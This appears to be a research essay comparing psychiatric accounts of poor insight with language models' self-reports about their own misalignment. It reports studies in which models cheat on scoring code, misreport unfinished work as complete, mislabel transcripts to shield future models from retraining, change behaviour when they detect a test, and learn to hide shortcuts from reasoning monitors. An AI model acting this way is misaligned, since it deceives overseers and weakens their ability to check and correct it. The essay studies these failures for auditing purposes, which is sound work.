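Asking a model to choose between two descriptions hides a change of this size. If a model's self-description has moved a third of the way from aligned to misaligned, the aligned description is still the closer match, and the model can choose it on every trial. A score on a continuous scale shows the shift only to someone who knows the original model's score. An auditor who saw only a score of 0.35 might reasonably read it as "mostly aligned", but one who knew that the original model scored 0.04 would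 have reason for concern.

A higher score may reflect random or ambiguous answers rather than an admission. A model that answered every question at random would average about 0.5, and the GPT-4.1 researchers gave ambiguous answers 0.5 in two of the four formats. They observed that code models often produced random or irrelevant output. A model that answered at random 70% of the time and called itself aligned the rest of the time would score 0.35, even if it had no representation of its own misalignment.

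Whether a model has partial insight or is answering at random may not matter much to an auditor, because a model that has begun to answer such questions at random also needs investigating. But it matters for the clinical comparison, where confusion is distinct from partial insight. The full-size GPT-4.1 trivia model is a clearer case of admission, because random answers cannot explain its score of 0.89 on being unhelpful.

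Even for models that admit to harm, the question format affects how misaligned they appear. The GPT-4.1 trivia models looked most misaligned when they had to choose between two words and least misaligned when they had to give a number. An unqualified statement that a model "knows" or "doesn't know" that it is harmful will therefore be wrong for some question formats.

### Are traits that fit the self-description denied?

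Neither study set out to test the clinical argument, so applying their results to it is an interpretation. The argument predicts that a speaker will deny a harmful trait because it fits the speaker's self-image. The Qwen models showed the opposite pattern. The financial model, which treats harmful answers as typical of itself, identifies as misaligned, while the insecure-code model, which treats them as foreign to it, identifies as aligned.

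People can behave in the same way. Narcissistic students and recruits described themselves as more arrogant than others did, because arrogance was part of how they saw themselves. The inverted-persona models are more like a miser who sincerely thinks he is generous and so denies being stingy.

According to the persona selection model, fine-tuning changes which character a language model portrays. This easily explains the coherent cases, in which a model behaves harmfully and admits it, because a malicious character would call itself misaligned. The inverted cases, in which a model behaves harmfully but claims to be safe, are harder to explain. The researchers suggest that some datasets may strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those that affect self-description. Another possibility is that the model portrays a character who conceals the harm it does by claiming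 to be safe.

However, this reversal is partly circular. Models are reporting on themselves both when they claim an answer as their own and when they choose a description of themselves, so agreement between the two may show only that they answer consistently. A better test would measure whether harm fits a model's goals and values without asking the model whether it is harmful.

The GPT-4.1 results come closer to this. The hypothetical scenarios ask what a model would choose, and the moral questionnaire includes statements about caring for others. On the care scale, −0.5 is the caring end and +0.5 the opposite. The table shows the six misaligned models:

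| Model | Harmful choices | Care score | Measured harm | Self-assessed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, full | 1.00 | +0.25 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Trivia, mini | 0.95 | +0.10 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trivia, nano | 0.82 | +0.10 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Code, full | 0.10 | −0.47 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Code, mini | 0.27 | −0.44 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Code, nano | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The trivia models' harmful behaviour is consistent with their choices and the values they endorse, and all three give themselves high harm scores. The code models' harmful behaviour conflicts with their choices and endorsed values, but they do not consistently deny it in their self-reports. The mini code model's self-rated harm is less than half its measured harm. The full-size code model rates itself as more harmful than its measured score, rather like a patient with OCD who reports an impulse that horrifies them.

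The evidence that models admit harm that fits their self-description is thus better than the evidence that they deny harm that clashes with it. Even the evidence for admission needs some caution, because a habit of reversing normal answers would produce the whole trivia pattern. The three coherent-persona Qwen models are stronger evidence, since it is hard to see why training on bad medical advice would create such a habit when training on bad legal advice would not.

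There is little evidence, then, that these models will deny having a harmful trait because they have it. Blandfort and Pawar found that ordinary models gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, whereas coherent-persona models have no favourable self-description.

### Does a model that admits harm see it as a problem?

A model that calls itself misaligned admits that it departs from some standard, but not that the standard is a good one. The head chef could likewise agree that she is a tyrant and still think her kitchen needs one. Neither study asked the models whether their harmful answers were bad or whether they ought to change, so the evidence on this point is indirect.

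Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers moved its average care score from −0.43 to +0.15, and realignment moved it back to −0.47. Fine-tuning on insecure code barely changed the score (−0.37). If the scores are accurate, the trivia models no longer endorse the standard that their conduct violates, while the code models still do. When asked what they would do without oversight, the trivia models also gave answers such as world domination, but these are stock answers for a fictional villain and may be weak evidence of how the models evaluate harm.

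When the Qwen models rated each other's answers on a five-point scale, the financial model typically gave about 3 to answers that the judge had scored 1, the most harmless rating. This suggests that it is poor at telling harmless advice from harmful advice. Its admission of misalignment may be correct, but it cannot be based on sound judgement of which answers are harmful.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true. They scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. In Llama 3.3 70B, emergent misalignment raised the scores of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28. Fine-tuning the model to speak as a historical figure such as Darwin raised the scores of false statements from that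 figure's era by only 0.05.

The misaligned model also defended 56% of its false claims when a user questioned them, compared with 14% for the models fine-tuned on historical figures. Those models apparently still represented the modern facts while speaking in character. Emergent misalignment seems to have changed the model more deeply, though Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may detect how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true.

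If a model represents a harmful falsehood as closer to true, it may be less likely to treat repeating it as a fault. This fits the idea that some misaligned models have the first part of insight, recognising the trait, but lack the second, recognising that it is a problem. The evidence is only suggestive, because judging a claim about history is different from judging one's own conduct.

The score-prediction test bears on whether models know how others see them. Regression to the mean could explain the Qwen models' errors, so the errors do not establish that the models misjudge their reputation. But a model that sincerely represented itself as safe should presumably have expected better scores than one that called itself misaligned, and the inverted-persona models did not clearly expect better scores. Their denial may therefore be limited to questions about what kind of system they are.

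### Changing how a model represents itself

The evidence so far only shows whether self-description and conduct correlate. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to change models' ability to represent themselves and then measured their conduct, in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They used GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 32B and Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance.

When asked "Who are you?" 100 times each, the original models gave consistent answers and named the right developer. After harmful fine-tuning, most models gave many different answers and were often wrong about who had made them. Most also fell to about chance accuracy at telling their own news summaries from those of a Claude model.

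The models with fragmented identities included versions of Qwen 2.5 32B fine-tuned on risky financial advice and bad medical advice. The other study found coherent personas after fine-tuning the same model on the same kinds of data. The training runs were separate, so the models may have differed, but it seems that a model can call itself misaligned almost every time and still give inconsistent answers about its name and who built it. Its persona is coherent only in the sense that its harmful behaviour matches its self-reported misalignment.

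GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code was the exception. It still identified itself correctly in ordinary conversation and failed to do so only when the researchers asked for its answers as a Python string. Conditional misalignment could help explain why models trained on insecure code often call themselves aligned. An ordinary question about the model itself may elicit something close to the original assistant, while a code-like prompt elicits a different character. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the insecure-code Qwen model also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions.

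Tagade and colleagues then trained models on 2,000 pairs of news summaries to pick out the one they had written. They measured misalignment as the average of four tests, including scenarios in which a model could disable its oversight or frame a colleague. In GPT-4.1 models misaligned by training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, self-recognition training reduced the average from 0.49 to near the original 0.03. But training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions worked about equally well, so the repair did not depend on self-recognition.

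Self-recognition training had a clearer advantage as prevention. When the researchers gave it to GPT-4.1 before the harmful fine-tuning, it was the only one of four kinds of training that improved results on all four tests. It was not always the best option for the other two models, but it never made their results substantially worse, as training on correct financial or medical advice sometimes did. Qwen, for example, was more misaligned after risky financial training if it had first been trained on either kind of correct advice than if it had received no preventive training.

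To test whether a disturbed self-model contributes to misalignment, the researchers also trained models on the same summaries with random labels, so the "correct" answer did not depend on who wrote each summary. This increased misalignment in Qwen and Seed. The researchers could not measure the GPT-4.1 versions because OpenAI's safety checks rejected them. The result suggests that confusing a model about its identity makes it more misaligned, but rewarding arbitrary answers might have the same effect. Training with random labels on a task unrelated to identity would help separate these explanations.

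Self-descriptions can also spread misalignment. When the researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on a misaligned model's answers to questions about itself, the new model became slightly more misaligned than the one that had supplied the answers. Mixing the original model's self-descriptions into harmful training data reduced misalignment more than mixing in ordinary harmless examples did.

Training a model to say certain things about itself can therefore change how it behaves, which makes it harder to treat its self-reports as a neutral measure of its behaviour. The effect is inconsistent, however. The Qwen persona researchers fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, and then on harmful advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful advice, but their measured harm was almost the same. When the researchers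 reversed the order, self-rated misalignment and measured harm both fell.

An intervention that changes a model's self-reports without changing its behaviour could make the reports more or less accurate, depending on what the model reported before. Tagade and colleagues measured whether their interventions made models less harmful, but not whether the models became better at estimating how harmful they still were. Self-recognition training may make a model safer, make it better informed about its own behaviour, or only teach it to recognise its own summaries.

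## Telling sincere error from concealment

A model that gives a false account of its conduct may lack accurate information about it, or may have that information and give a different answer. Poor insight predicts sincere denial, so it can only explain the first case. Inverted-persona models, which behave harmfully but identify as aligned, could be in either case.

Sincere error and concealment need different remedies. Showing a sincerely mistaken model a record of its past answers might correct the mistake, but a model that conceals its conduct already has that information. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about harmful actions: a model that fails to notice a harm needs different safeguards from one that notices it and goes ahead.

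Psychologists who study flattering answers to questionnaires distinguish self-deception, in which people believe the flattering answer, from impression management, in which they give it to influence an audience. A job applicant who calls himself punctual may have forgotten the mornings he was late, or he may remember them and hide them to get the job. One way to find out is to ask him again anonymously, since he has no reason to change his answer if he believes it.

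It is harder to say what a language model believes. In practice, researchers can treat a model as representing the truth if the correct information affects something else it produces, such as its written reasoning or its answer to another question. Concealment in this sense doesn't require a wish to deceive. There are three main ways to look for it:

| Test | Result if the model is sincerely mistaken | Result if the model is concealing |
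|---|---|---|
| Change what a false answer would achieve | The error stays the same | The error shrinks when there is nothing to gain |
| Get at the same information through an unrelated question | The error persists | The answer is accurate |
| Compare written reasoning with the final answer | Both are wrong | The reasoning is right and the answer is wrong |

### Changing the incentive

Suppose an investment assistant recommends risky products in 40% of conversations but reports doing so in 10%. An auditor repeats the question, telling the model in half the trials that developers will retrain any model that reports a high rate, and in the other half that they will retrain any that reports a low one. A sincerely mistaken model should answer 10% in both conditions. If it answers 40% when a low figure would lead to retraining, it may have already had the correct figure, or it may simply have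 picked a higher number. The auditor can distinguish these explanations by asking about several behaviours with different rates and checking whether the new answers are accurate for each.

Lynch and colleagues ran a similar test on reports about another model. They gave judge models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, for instance by declining to help maintain a surveillance system. The judge had to label whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to discourage such refusals in future models. In another, they would use transcripts labelled "compliant" for the same purpose. A third version mentioned no consequence.

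Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of trials when the correct one would have discouraged refusals. Its error rate was 27.8% when the prompt stated no consequence and 16.7% when the consequence was reversed. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% when the consequence was reversed. The transcripts were the same in every condition, so careless reading cannot explain these differences.

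Stating the consequence raised Mythos Preview's error rate by about 58 percentage points. Without that statement, the error rate was 27.8%, and most of that error may be sincere. In the cases Lynch and colleagues inspected, the judges usually argued that refusing a harmful instruction was a way of complying with a higher-level one.

It is less clear that the additional errors were lies. People can also have a motive to deceive themselves, and an applicant who badly wants to be punctual may forget the late mornings more easily. An incentive can change what someone believes as well as what they are willing to say, and this test picks up both effects.

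Two follow-up experiments help separate sincere error from concealment. When Lynch and colleagues defined any refusal as non-compliance, whatever its motive, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. In 75.6% of trials it gave no valid label, mostly because it declined to choose. Much of its mislabelling therefore seems to have depended on having a defensible reading of the rule. The other experiment kept the looser rule but gave the judges a "decline to label" option. Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 16.7%, but both rates fell to 3.3% or less when the consequence was reversed. Some judges wrote in their reasoning that the literal answer was "non-compliant" before giving the other label, which is hard to describe as a sincere mistake.

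These judges were not describing their own conduct, although in some of its reasoning Opus 4.8 treated the label as a way to protect future versions of itself. Lynch and colleagues also chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. GPT-5.5's lower error rate of 11.1% is therefore weak evidence that it is a more honest judge in general.

The test also assumes that the model believes the stated incentive is real. In a tentative experiment in November 2026, peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). A model this sensitive to being tested might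 recognise both incentives as a test and give the same false answer under each. An auditor could then mistake its consistency for sincerity.

### Asking another question

A model that denies a tendency when asked directly may still reveal what it represents about that tendency when a question doesn't call for a confession. For example, Blandfort and Pawar got higher estimates of harmful behaviour by asking models about AI agents in general.

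METR, which tests AI models' capabilities and risks, gave OpenAI's o3 programming and research tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that o3 sometimes exploited the scoring code instead of solving the problem. It did so in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and in every run of one task from another set.

Models of that period would explain why cheating was wrong and claim they would never do it, but cheated anyway. After o3 had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were in line with what users wanted.

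o3's ten "no" answers show that it could recognise the plan as contrary to the user's wishes. They don't show that it had recognised this before METR asked, because it could read the plan in the conversation when answering. A useful check would be to show the same plan to a second model as someone else's work. If that model also said "no" every time, o3's answers would be evidence only that it could read the plan competently.

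The general denial does not look much like concealment either. o3 labelled one of its exploits a "shortcut path" in a code comment, and METR found that the models described their cheating accurately in the transcripts. A model trying to hide its cheating would have had good reason to leave that comment out. A likelier explanation is that "I would never cheat" was a trained self-description, unaffected by what o3 actually did.

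METR also considers whether models see such tasks as games that allow unconventional solutions. If so, o3 might be cheating by METR's standard but not by its own. However, telling o3 not to cheat on one of the tasks made almost no difference. It also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences.

On tasks like the one with the ten answers, o3's answers were wrong about whether it had the tendency but right that the conduct was a problem. The head chef shows the reverse pattern, since she knows she is arrogant but sees nothing wrong with it. o3's answers also count against the clinical argument, which attributes denial to not seeing the conduct as a problem.

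### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check whether the two agree. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent whose task was to update a set of software tests. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. It then wrote "Integration Tests Converted", with a check mark, in its summary for the user.

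The agent had written down the correct information just before it gave the misleading report, so poor insight does not explain the discrepancy. Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

Two experiments with misaligned models produced seemingly conflicting results on how often misaligned reasoning precedes an aligned answer. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat during training on coding tasks and then became more broadly misaligned. In 40% to 80% of its misaligned responses, misaligned reasoning led to an aligned final answer. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites that result and looked for the same pattern in Qwen3.5-9B, which he had fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. He found it in under 2% of replies to questions about whether the model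 would seek more resources or influence than its task needed.

These percentages are not directly comparable because MacDiarmid and colleagues' figure is a share of misaligned responses, while Kaplan's is a share of all replies, most of which were aligned in both reasoning and answer. Kaplan's published figures allow a fairer comparison. In the model trained entirely on harmful advice, about 57 of 335 replies had misaligned reasoning, a misaligned answer or both. Five of those 57 (9%) had misaligned reasoning and an aligned answer.

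When three quarters of the advice was harmful, the count was 6 out of about 23 (26%). But it was 4 out of about 16 (25%) in a model trained only on correct advice, so some of these cases may be labelling errors. Kaplan checked his automatic classifier on answers but not on reasoning. The pattern seems rarer in his models, but by much less than comparing 2% with 40% suggests.

Kaplan's model trained on 75% harmful advice gave harmful answers to 2% of medical questions with reasoning switched on and 42% with it off. If the model's self-reports indicated that it almost never gives harmful advice, an auditor might mistake this difference in settings for a lie.

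One of Kaplan's explanations is that the fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning allows the original safety training to affect the answer again. Replacing the reasoning with a string of dots, which cannot contain a plan to hide anything, also seemed to make the model behave somewhat better on the questions about resources and influence, although this result is uncertain.

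A model's reasoning can also be misleading, so agreement between its reasoning and its final answer doesn't prove sincerity. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments using open models. Some of the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. Comparing the two would wrongly class such a model as sincere if its final answer also described an honest attempt.

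Looking at internal activity does not yet solve the problem. Kaplan measured how far fine-tuning moved Qwen along an internal direction associated with seeking power. Training on correct medical advice moved the model about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, but the correct advice did not make its behaviour less aligned. An auditor who relied on that measurement alone could accuse a harmless model of hiding something.

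### Training that removes the report

Developers can weaken these tests through training. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning and measured how often the model took shortcuts (reward hacks) without mentioning them.

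The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to those features, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

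Someone who monitored only the wording would have thought the model was improving. Psychiatric patients can also seem to improve when they learn that talking about their voices delays discharge and so stop mentioning them. This change might even count as progress on the insight scales that Curk and colleagues criticise.

It is unclear whether the model was concealing its shortcuts. It may still have represented them as cheating and only stopped writing that down, or the training may also have changed how it represented them. In either case, its written reasoning had become worse evidence.

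METR warned in 2025 that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could produce subtler cheating. It suggested using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring code and then fixing them, which removes the reward for cheating without adding an incentive to conceal it.

For an audit it described in March 2025, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and trained it not to admit to that objective when asked. Because the researchers knew the objective, they knew the model's denials were false. Models like this can test whether an auditor's methods work, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces concealment. Other researchers have trained models to confess, which tests whether concealment can be reversed.

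### Misrepresentation or inability

Current models more often give false reports about a piece of work than about their own character. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, draws mainly on one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often skipped the trickier parts and then presented the work as finished. Their write-ups left out the gaps or mentioned them where a reader could easily miss them. The author used the models for unusually demanding work and expects such problems to be rarer in ordinary programming.

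When the author asked a model directly whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. This suggests that the information was available, but the model may have checked its work only when asked. It may also have agreed with a user who sounded doubtful. One could test for this by asking the same question after the model has completed all the instructions. If it still answers "no", its earlier admission is not evidence that it knew the work was incomplete.

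When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the models often made excuses, such as time limits that did not exist, but they responded much better to a hint from a human user. This difference looks like impression management, but the author found it hard to tell whether the models believed their excuses. The author suspects motivated reasoning and confabulation, which would be closer to self-deception, more than a deliberate plan.

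Changing a model's instructions can help rule out inability as the reason for an omission. Suppose a coding agent does not mention that a missing file blocked part of its work, but reports such obstacles once its instructions ask for them. It was evidently able to report the obstacle earlier, so it may have been hiding it, or it may simply not have considered it worth mentioning. Changing the instructions is an easy fix in either case, so the distinction matters less here than it does for a model that keeps denying a problem when asked.

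Blatant cheating may be becoming less common. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so o3's cheating rates are a poor guide to those of current models. METR had cautioned, though, that evaluators would need to look more carefully if blatant cheating disappeared. Its 2026 assessment of AI agents rates how far an agent overstepped its limits separately from how deceptive it was about it (METR, 2026). An agent that cheats less but is more deceptive about it would therefore not count as a simple improvement.

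peralice found a reason for such caution. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark where the next best model cheated in about 30%. At first even some of the 10% looked like grading errors, because the model's descriptions of its solutions seemed innocent. But the numbers in those descriptions differed slightly from the numbers in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did.

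peralice calls this lying, but a model could also misreport a number through carelessness. If it were only careless, its mistakes should make its work look worse about as often as they make it look better. Mistakes that nearly always flatter the work would point to a bias, though the bias could be sincere, like the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found in models predicting their own success. A researcher could also ask the model to describe similar code by another model. If it gets the numbers right there and wrong only in its own work, it is able to read the code, and the researcher can go on to test whether changing the incentive changes the description.

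## Whether models have the stable self the clinical account assumes

When clinicians explain why a narcissistic patient denies a fault, they assume he has a self that persists from one interview to the next, a self-image he values, and a motive to protect that image. A language model can produce the same denial without obviously having any of these. If it lacks them, the clinical explanation does not apply, even where the clinical prediction is correct.

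### What a model has in place of a self

A patient who returns after a week is the same person, with the same habits and some memory of the first interview. A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, also stay the same until the developer changes them. But nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless a product adds a memory feature. The unchanged weights are enough to give a model lasting habits and tendencies, but a lasting self would also require roughly the same character to appear in each conversation.

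Models often describe themselves flatteringly. For example, ordinary models estimated lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. It is less clear whether they value these self-descriptions. People who value a self-image tend to cling to it despite contrary evidence, whereas a little training can replace a model's. Evans told Qureshi about a model that his team fine-tuned on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite kind of soup, which together fit Adolf Hitler. Afterwards the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the team had kept politics out of the training data. The comparison with people is slightly unfair, since fine-tuning edits the weights directly and nobody knows how well a human self-image would survive the equivalent.

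The evidence for a motive is stronger, if "motive" means only that a model's answers depend on what they would achieve. Claude Opus 4.8 mislabelled another model's refusals far more often when the correct labels would have discouraged refusals in future models. According to Qureshi, Evans also found that Claude gave a lower chance of the AI investment bubble bursting when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. But these errors favoured future models or the developer, so they are not evidence that a model protects its opinion of itself.

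### Two explanations of poor insight

*Insight in Schizophrenia* (Mohamed, Fleming and colleagues, 1999) describes two rival theories of poor insight. On the motivational theory, patients deceive themselves to preserve their self-esteem, which requires a self, a valued self-image and a motive to protect it. On the deficit theory, poor insight results directly from impaired cognition, which requires only that a process that normally keeps track of a person's condition has stopped working properly.

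Supporters of the deficit theory point to anosognosia, in which patients are unaware of their deficit after a brain injury. A typical patient cannot move his left side after a stroke in the right half of the brain. When asked to raise both arms, he raises the right one and insists that he has raised both.

Some psychiatrists have explained even anosognosia by motive. Weinstein and Kahn argued in 1955 that it occurred only in people who had always regarded illness as an imperfection and had a history of denying their inadequacies. *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes* (McGlynn and Schacter, 1989) lists several findings that this theory does not easily explain. One man had known for years that he was paraplegic and began to deny it only after a brain haemorrhage. A woman of 76 acknowledged her poor memory and her paralysed left arm but denied that her left leg was paralysed,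 and it is hard to see why her self-esteem would depend on the leg alone. The timing does not fit the theory either, because anosognosia usually appears straight after the injury and often fades within hours or days, whereas patients defending their self-esteem should deny more as they come to understand how bad their condition is.

Schacter's own model explains selective unawareness without appealing to a motive. In this model, separate brain systems handle functions such as movement, language and memory, and each sends a signal to an awareness system when its activity departs markedly from its resting level. If an injury damages one of these systems and also cuts its connection to the awareness system, no signal arrives. The awareness system then responds as if nothing had changed, so a patient who can't move a leg, for example, reports that it is fine. If the injury damages the awareness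 system itself, the patient should be unaware of every deficit.

McGlynn and Schacter call this a preliminary framework, and they don't rule out motivated denial. People with heart disease or cancer sometimes deny being ill even though they have no brain damage, and a brain-injured patient may do the same. At the time, nobody had firm criteria for telling motivated denial from denial caused by brain damage.

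The evidence from schizophrenia is mixed. Mohamed and colleagues rated 46 inpatients' awareness of each symptom and tested their executive functions, which include planning and mental flexibility. Patients who were less aware of symptoms such as flat emotion and lack of motivation did worse on a group of tests that included listing words beginning with a given letter, with a correlation of .41 after allowing for IQ. After the same adjustment, unawareness of symptoms such as hallucinations and delusions was not significantly related to any test score. The researchers suggest that other cognitive problems, or a motive to deceive oneself or others, may explain that unawareness. The significant correlations came from 12 comparisons, with fewer than 30 patients in each, so one of them could easily be due to chance.

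### Is anosognosia the closer comparison for models?

If a model under-reports harm because information about its conduct never reaches its self-description, it is more like a patient with anosognosia than a narcissist. The inverted-persona Qwen models, which behaved harmfully but identified as aligned, could fit this description, because their internal directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were almost unrelated. The same was true of the Qwen models that admitted to being misaligned, so this separation cannot fully explain why the inverted-persona models identified as aligned.

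In one study that McGlynn and Schacter review, patients with advanced Alzheimer's disease played down their own memory problems but judged their spouses' mental abilities accurately. The researchers took this as a sign of defensive denial. McGlynn and Schacter suggest instead that the patients relied on old knowledge of both people, which was still accurate for the spouses because only the patients had changed. A fine-tuned model whose trained self-description is out of date could likewise misjudge itself and still judge other models correctly.

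Another patient had jargon aphasia, a language disorder in which people speak fluently but make no sense. He listened to a recording of himself and was satisfied that it was good English, but when he heard the same words in someone else's voice, he called them incomprehensible. A model might likewise recognize a fault in another model's answers and be unaware of it in its own, which is a problem with testing its insight by asking it to judge those answers.

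Some patients show signs of knowing what they deny. They may call a paralysed limb a "dummy", or deny being ill yet show no surprise when told they need brain surgery. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 model labelled one of its exploits a "shortcut path", although models of that period would claim they never cheated.

However, anosognosia is the loss of an ability the patient used to have, and models may never have had it. Binder and colleagues' models needed training before they could predict their own answers. Patients with severe anosognosia also keep denying their deficit after repeated demonstrations, whereas o3 acknowledged, when METR asked, that its plan to cheat went against the user's wishes. Finally, a patient can observe paralysis when the doctor asks about it, but a model's tendency is spread over thousands of possible conversations.

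The direction of the errors is also hard to explain by poor insight. If a model's self-description no longer tracked its behaviour, it should go out of date whether the behaviour got worse or better, so a model that improved would keep reporting its old level of harm. In the realigned GPT-4.1 trivia models, self-assessed harm instead fell much further than measured harm, although the worst-of-ten scoring may exaggerate the difference. A monitoring deficit also cannot explain errors that shrink when the incentive changes.

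The deficit theory is still the better starting point for models, because it assumes less about them. But "anosognosia" suggests that a working ability was damaged. It seems more likely that most models never had accurate information about their own tendencies and learned an answer in training anyway.

### Chatbots as therapy clients

The best evidence against a stable self in language models is how much their self-descriptions change with the framing of the conversation. *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2026) cast ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. The researchers played the therapist, reassured the models that they were safe and supported, and asked open questions from a list written for human clients. They then gave the models more than 20 psychological questionnaires, with small wording changes such as replacing "the past week" with "your recent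 interactions with users".

The models told life stories in which training was a painful upbringing. Gemini compared the people who fine-tuned it to strict parents and described safety testing as gaslighting. Several scores were far above the cut-offs used to screen people. For example, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 88 out of 100 on a dissociation scale, where 30 is a common reference point, and got the maximum score for trauma-related shame. Khadangi and colleagues do not treat these scores as diagnoses or as evidence that the models suffer.

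The scores depended heavily on how the researchers presented the questionnaires. Given one question at a time, ChatGPT in extended thinking mode scored 12 out of 21 for anxiety, which is moderate for a person, and the maximum of 80 for worry. Given each questionnaire as a whole, it scored 0 for anxiety and 16 for worry, at or near the bottom of both scales. ChatGPT and Grok often recognised the complete questionnaires and gave healthier answers. Gemini often recognised them too, but its anxiety score rose from 15 to 19.

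In a later experiment with 100 sessions, the researchers kept the questions the same and varied the interviewer's manner. They gave the anxiety questionnaire one question at a time and also counted themes in the models' other answers. Emotional themes included shame, and technical ones included training and built-in limits:

| Interviewer's manner | Average anxiety score (0–21) | Sessions in the moderate or severe range | Emotional themes per answer | Technical themes per answer |
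|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 13.1 | 80% | 1.78 | 1.99 |
| Cognitive therapist | 14.0 | 96% | 2.39 | 2.07 |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% | 0.40 | 2.54 |
| Declines emotional involvement | 0.00 | 0% | 0.27 | 2.74 |

The models named the questionnaire correctly in every session, so recognition cannot explain these differences.

In a separate experiment, Gemini expressed far fewer of the themes to a warm interviewer than to a neutral one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it admitted to anxiety because it trusted a sympathetic therapist, as a guarded patient might. The questionnaire results also conflict with each other. All three model families scored fairly low on neuroticism, the personality trait that includes a tendency to worry, even though some versions scored at or near the maximum for worry itself.

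Khadangi and colleagues instead think the models have a stable pattern of response organised around training, evaluation and constraint, and that framing mostly affects whether the models express it in emotional or technical language. Some of their results support this. The themes were almost as common overall when every question came in a new chat as in continuous conversations, although they became more frequent as a continuous conversation went on. Telling a model that its account was wrong had no detectable effect. When the researchers banned technical words about training, shame still appeared in 44% of answers, compared with 42% without the ban. Some themes also appeared when the researchers replaced therapy with a performance review.

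But much of this stability may come from the questions and the scoring. Training and built-in limits count as themes, but every chatbot has been trained and has limits, so an accurate, unemotional answer would score on both. The question that drew the most themes was about how the model relates to the people who evaluate or rely on it, so the question itself brought up evaluation. The technical themes persisted with every kind of interviewer, while most of the distress disappeared when the interviewer was neutral. Shame still appeared when technical words were banned, but those sessions kept the therapy setting.

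HMP Global's *Can AI Chatbots Experience Trauma* summarises other researchers' objection that the models may be imitating accounts of trauma in their training text. Khadangi and colleagues answer that imitation would explain why a model can sound distressed, but not why the same few themes keep returning. A likely reason for the repetition is that a model asked for its life story has little to draw on except training, testing and replacement by a newer version.

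The Decoder objects that the models' stories do not match how language models behave. Gemini claimed that it would rather be useless than wrong, but language models often fail to admit that they don't know something. The study did not test whether the models' accounts of themselves predicted their behavior, so it cannot show whether this objection is right. The results also varied between developers. Anthropic's Claude refused to play the client and, according to The Decoder, treated the questions as attempts to get around its safety training.

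The motivational theory does not easily explain these results. A speaker protecting a flattering self-image should be reluctant to report shame and worthlessness, but the models readily reported both when the interviewer was warm.

### Stable denial without an ego

Some self-reports hardly vary. The inverted-persona Qwen models, for example, chose the aligned description in every trial. Every conversation starts from the same weights, so a disposition learned in training is present each time, even though the model has no memory of earlier conversations. Consistent denial is therefore not evidence that a model has an ego to protect.

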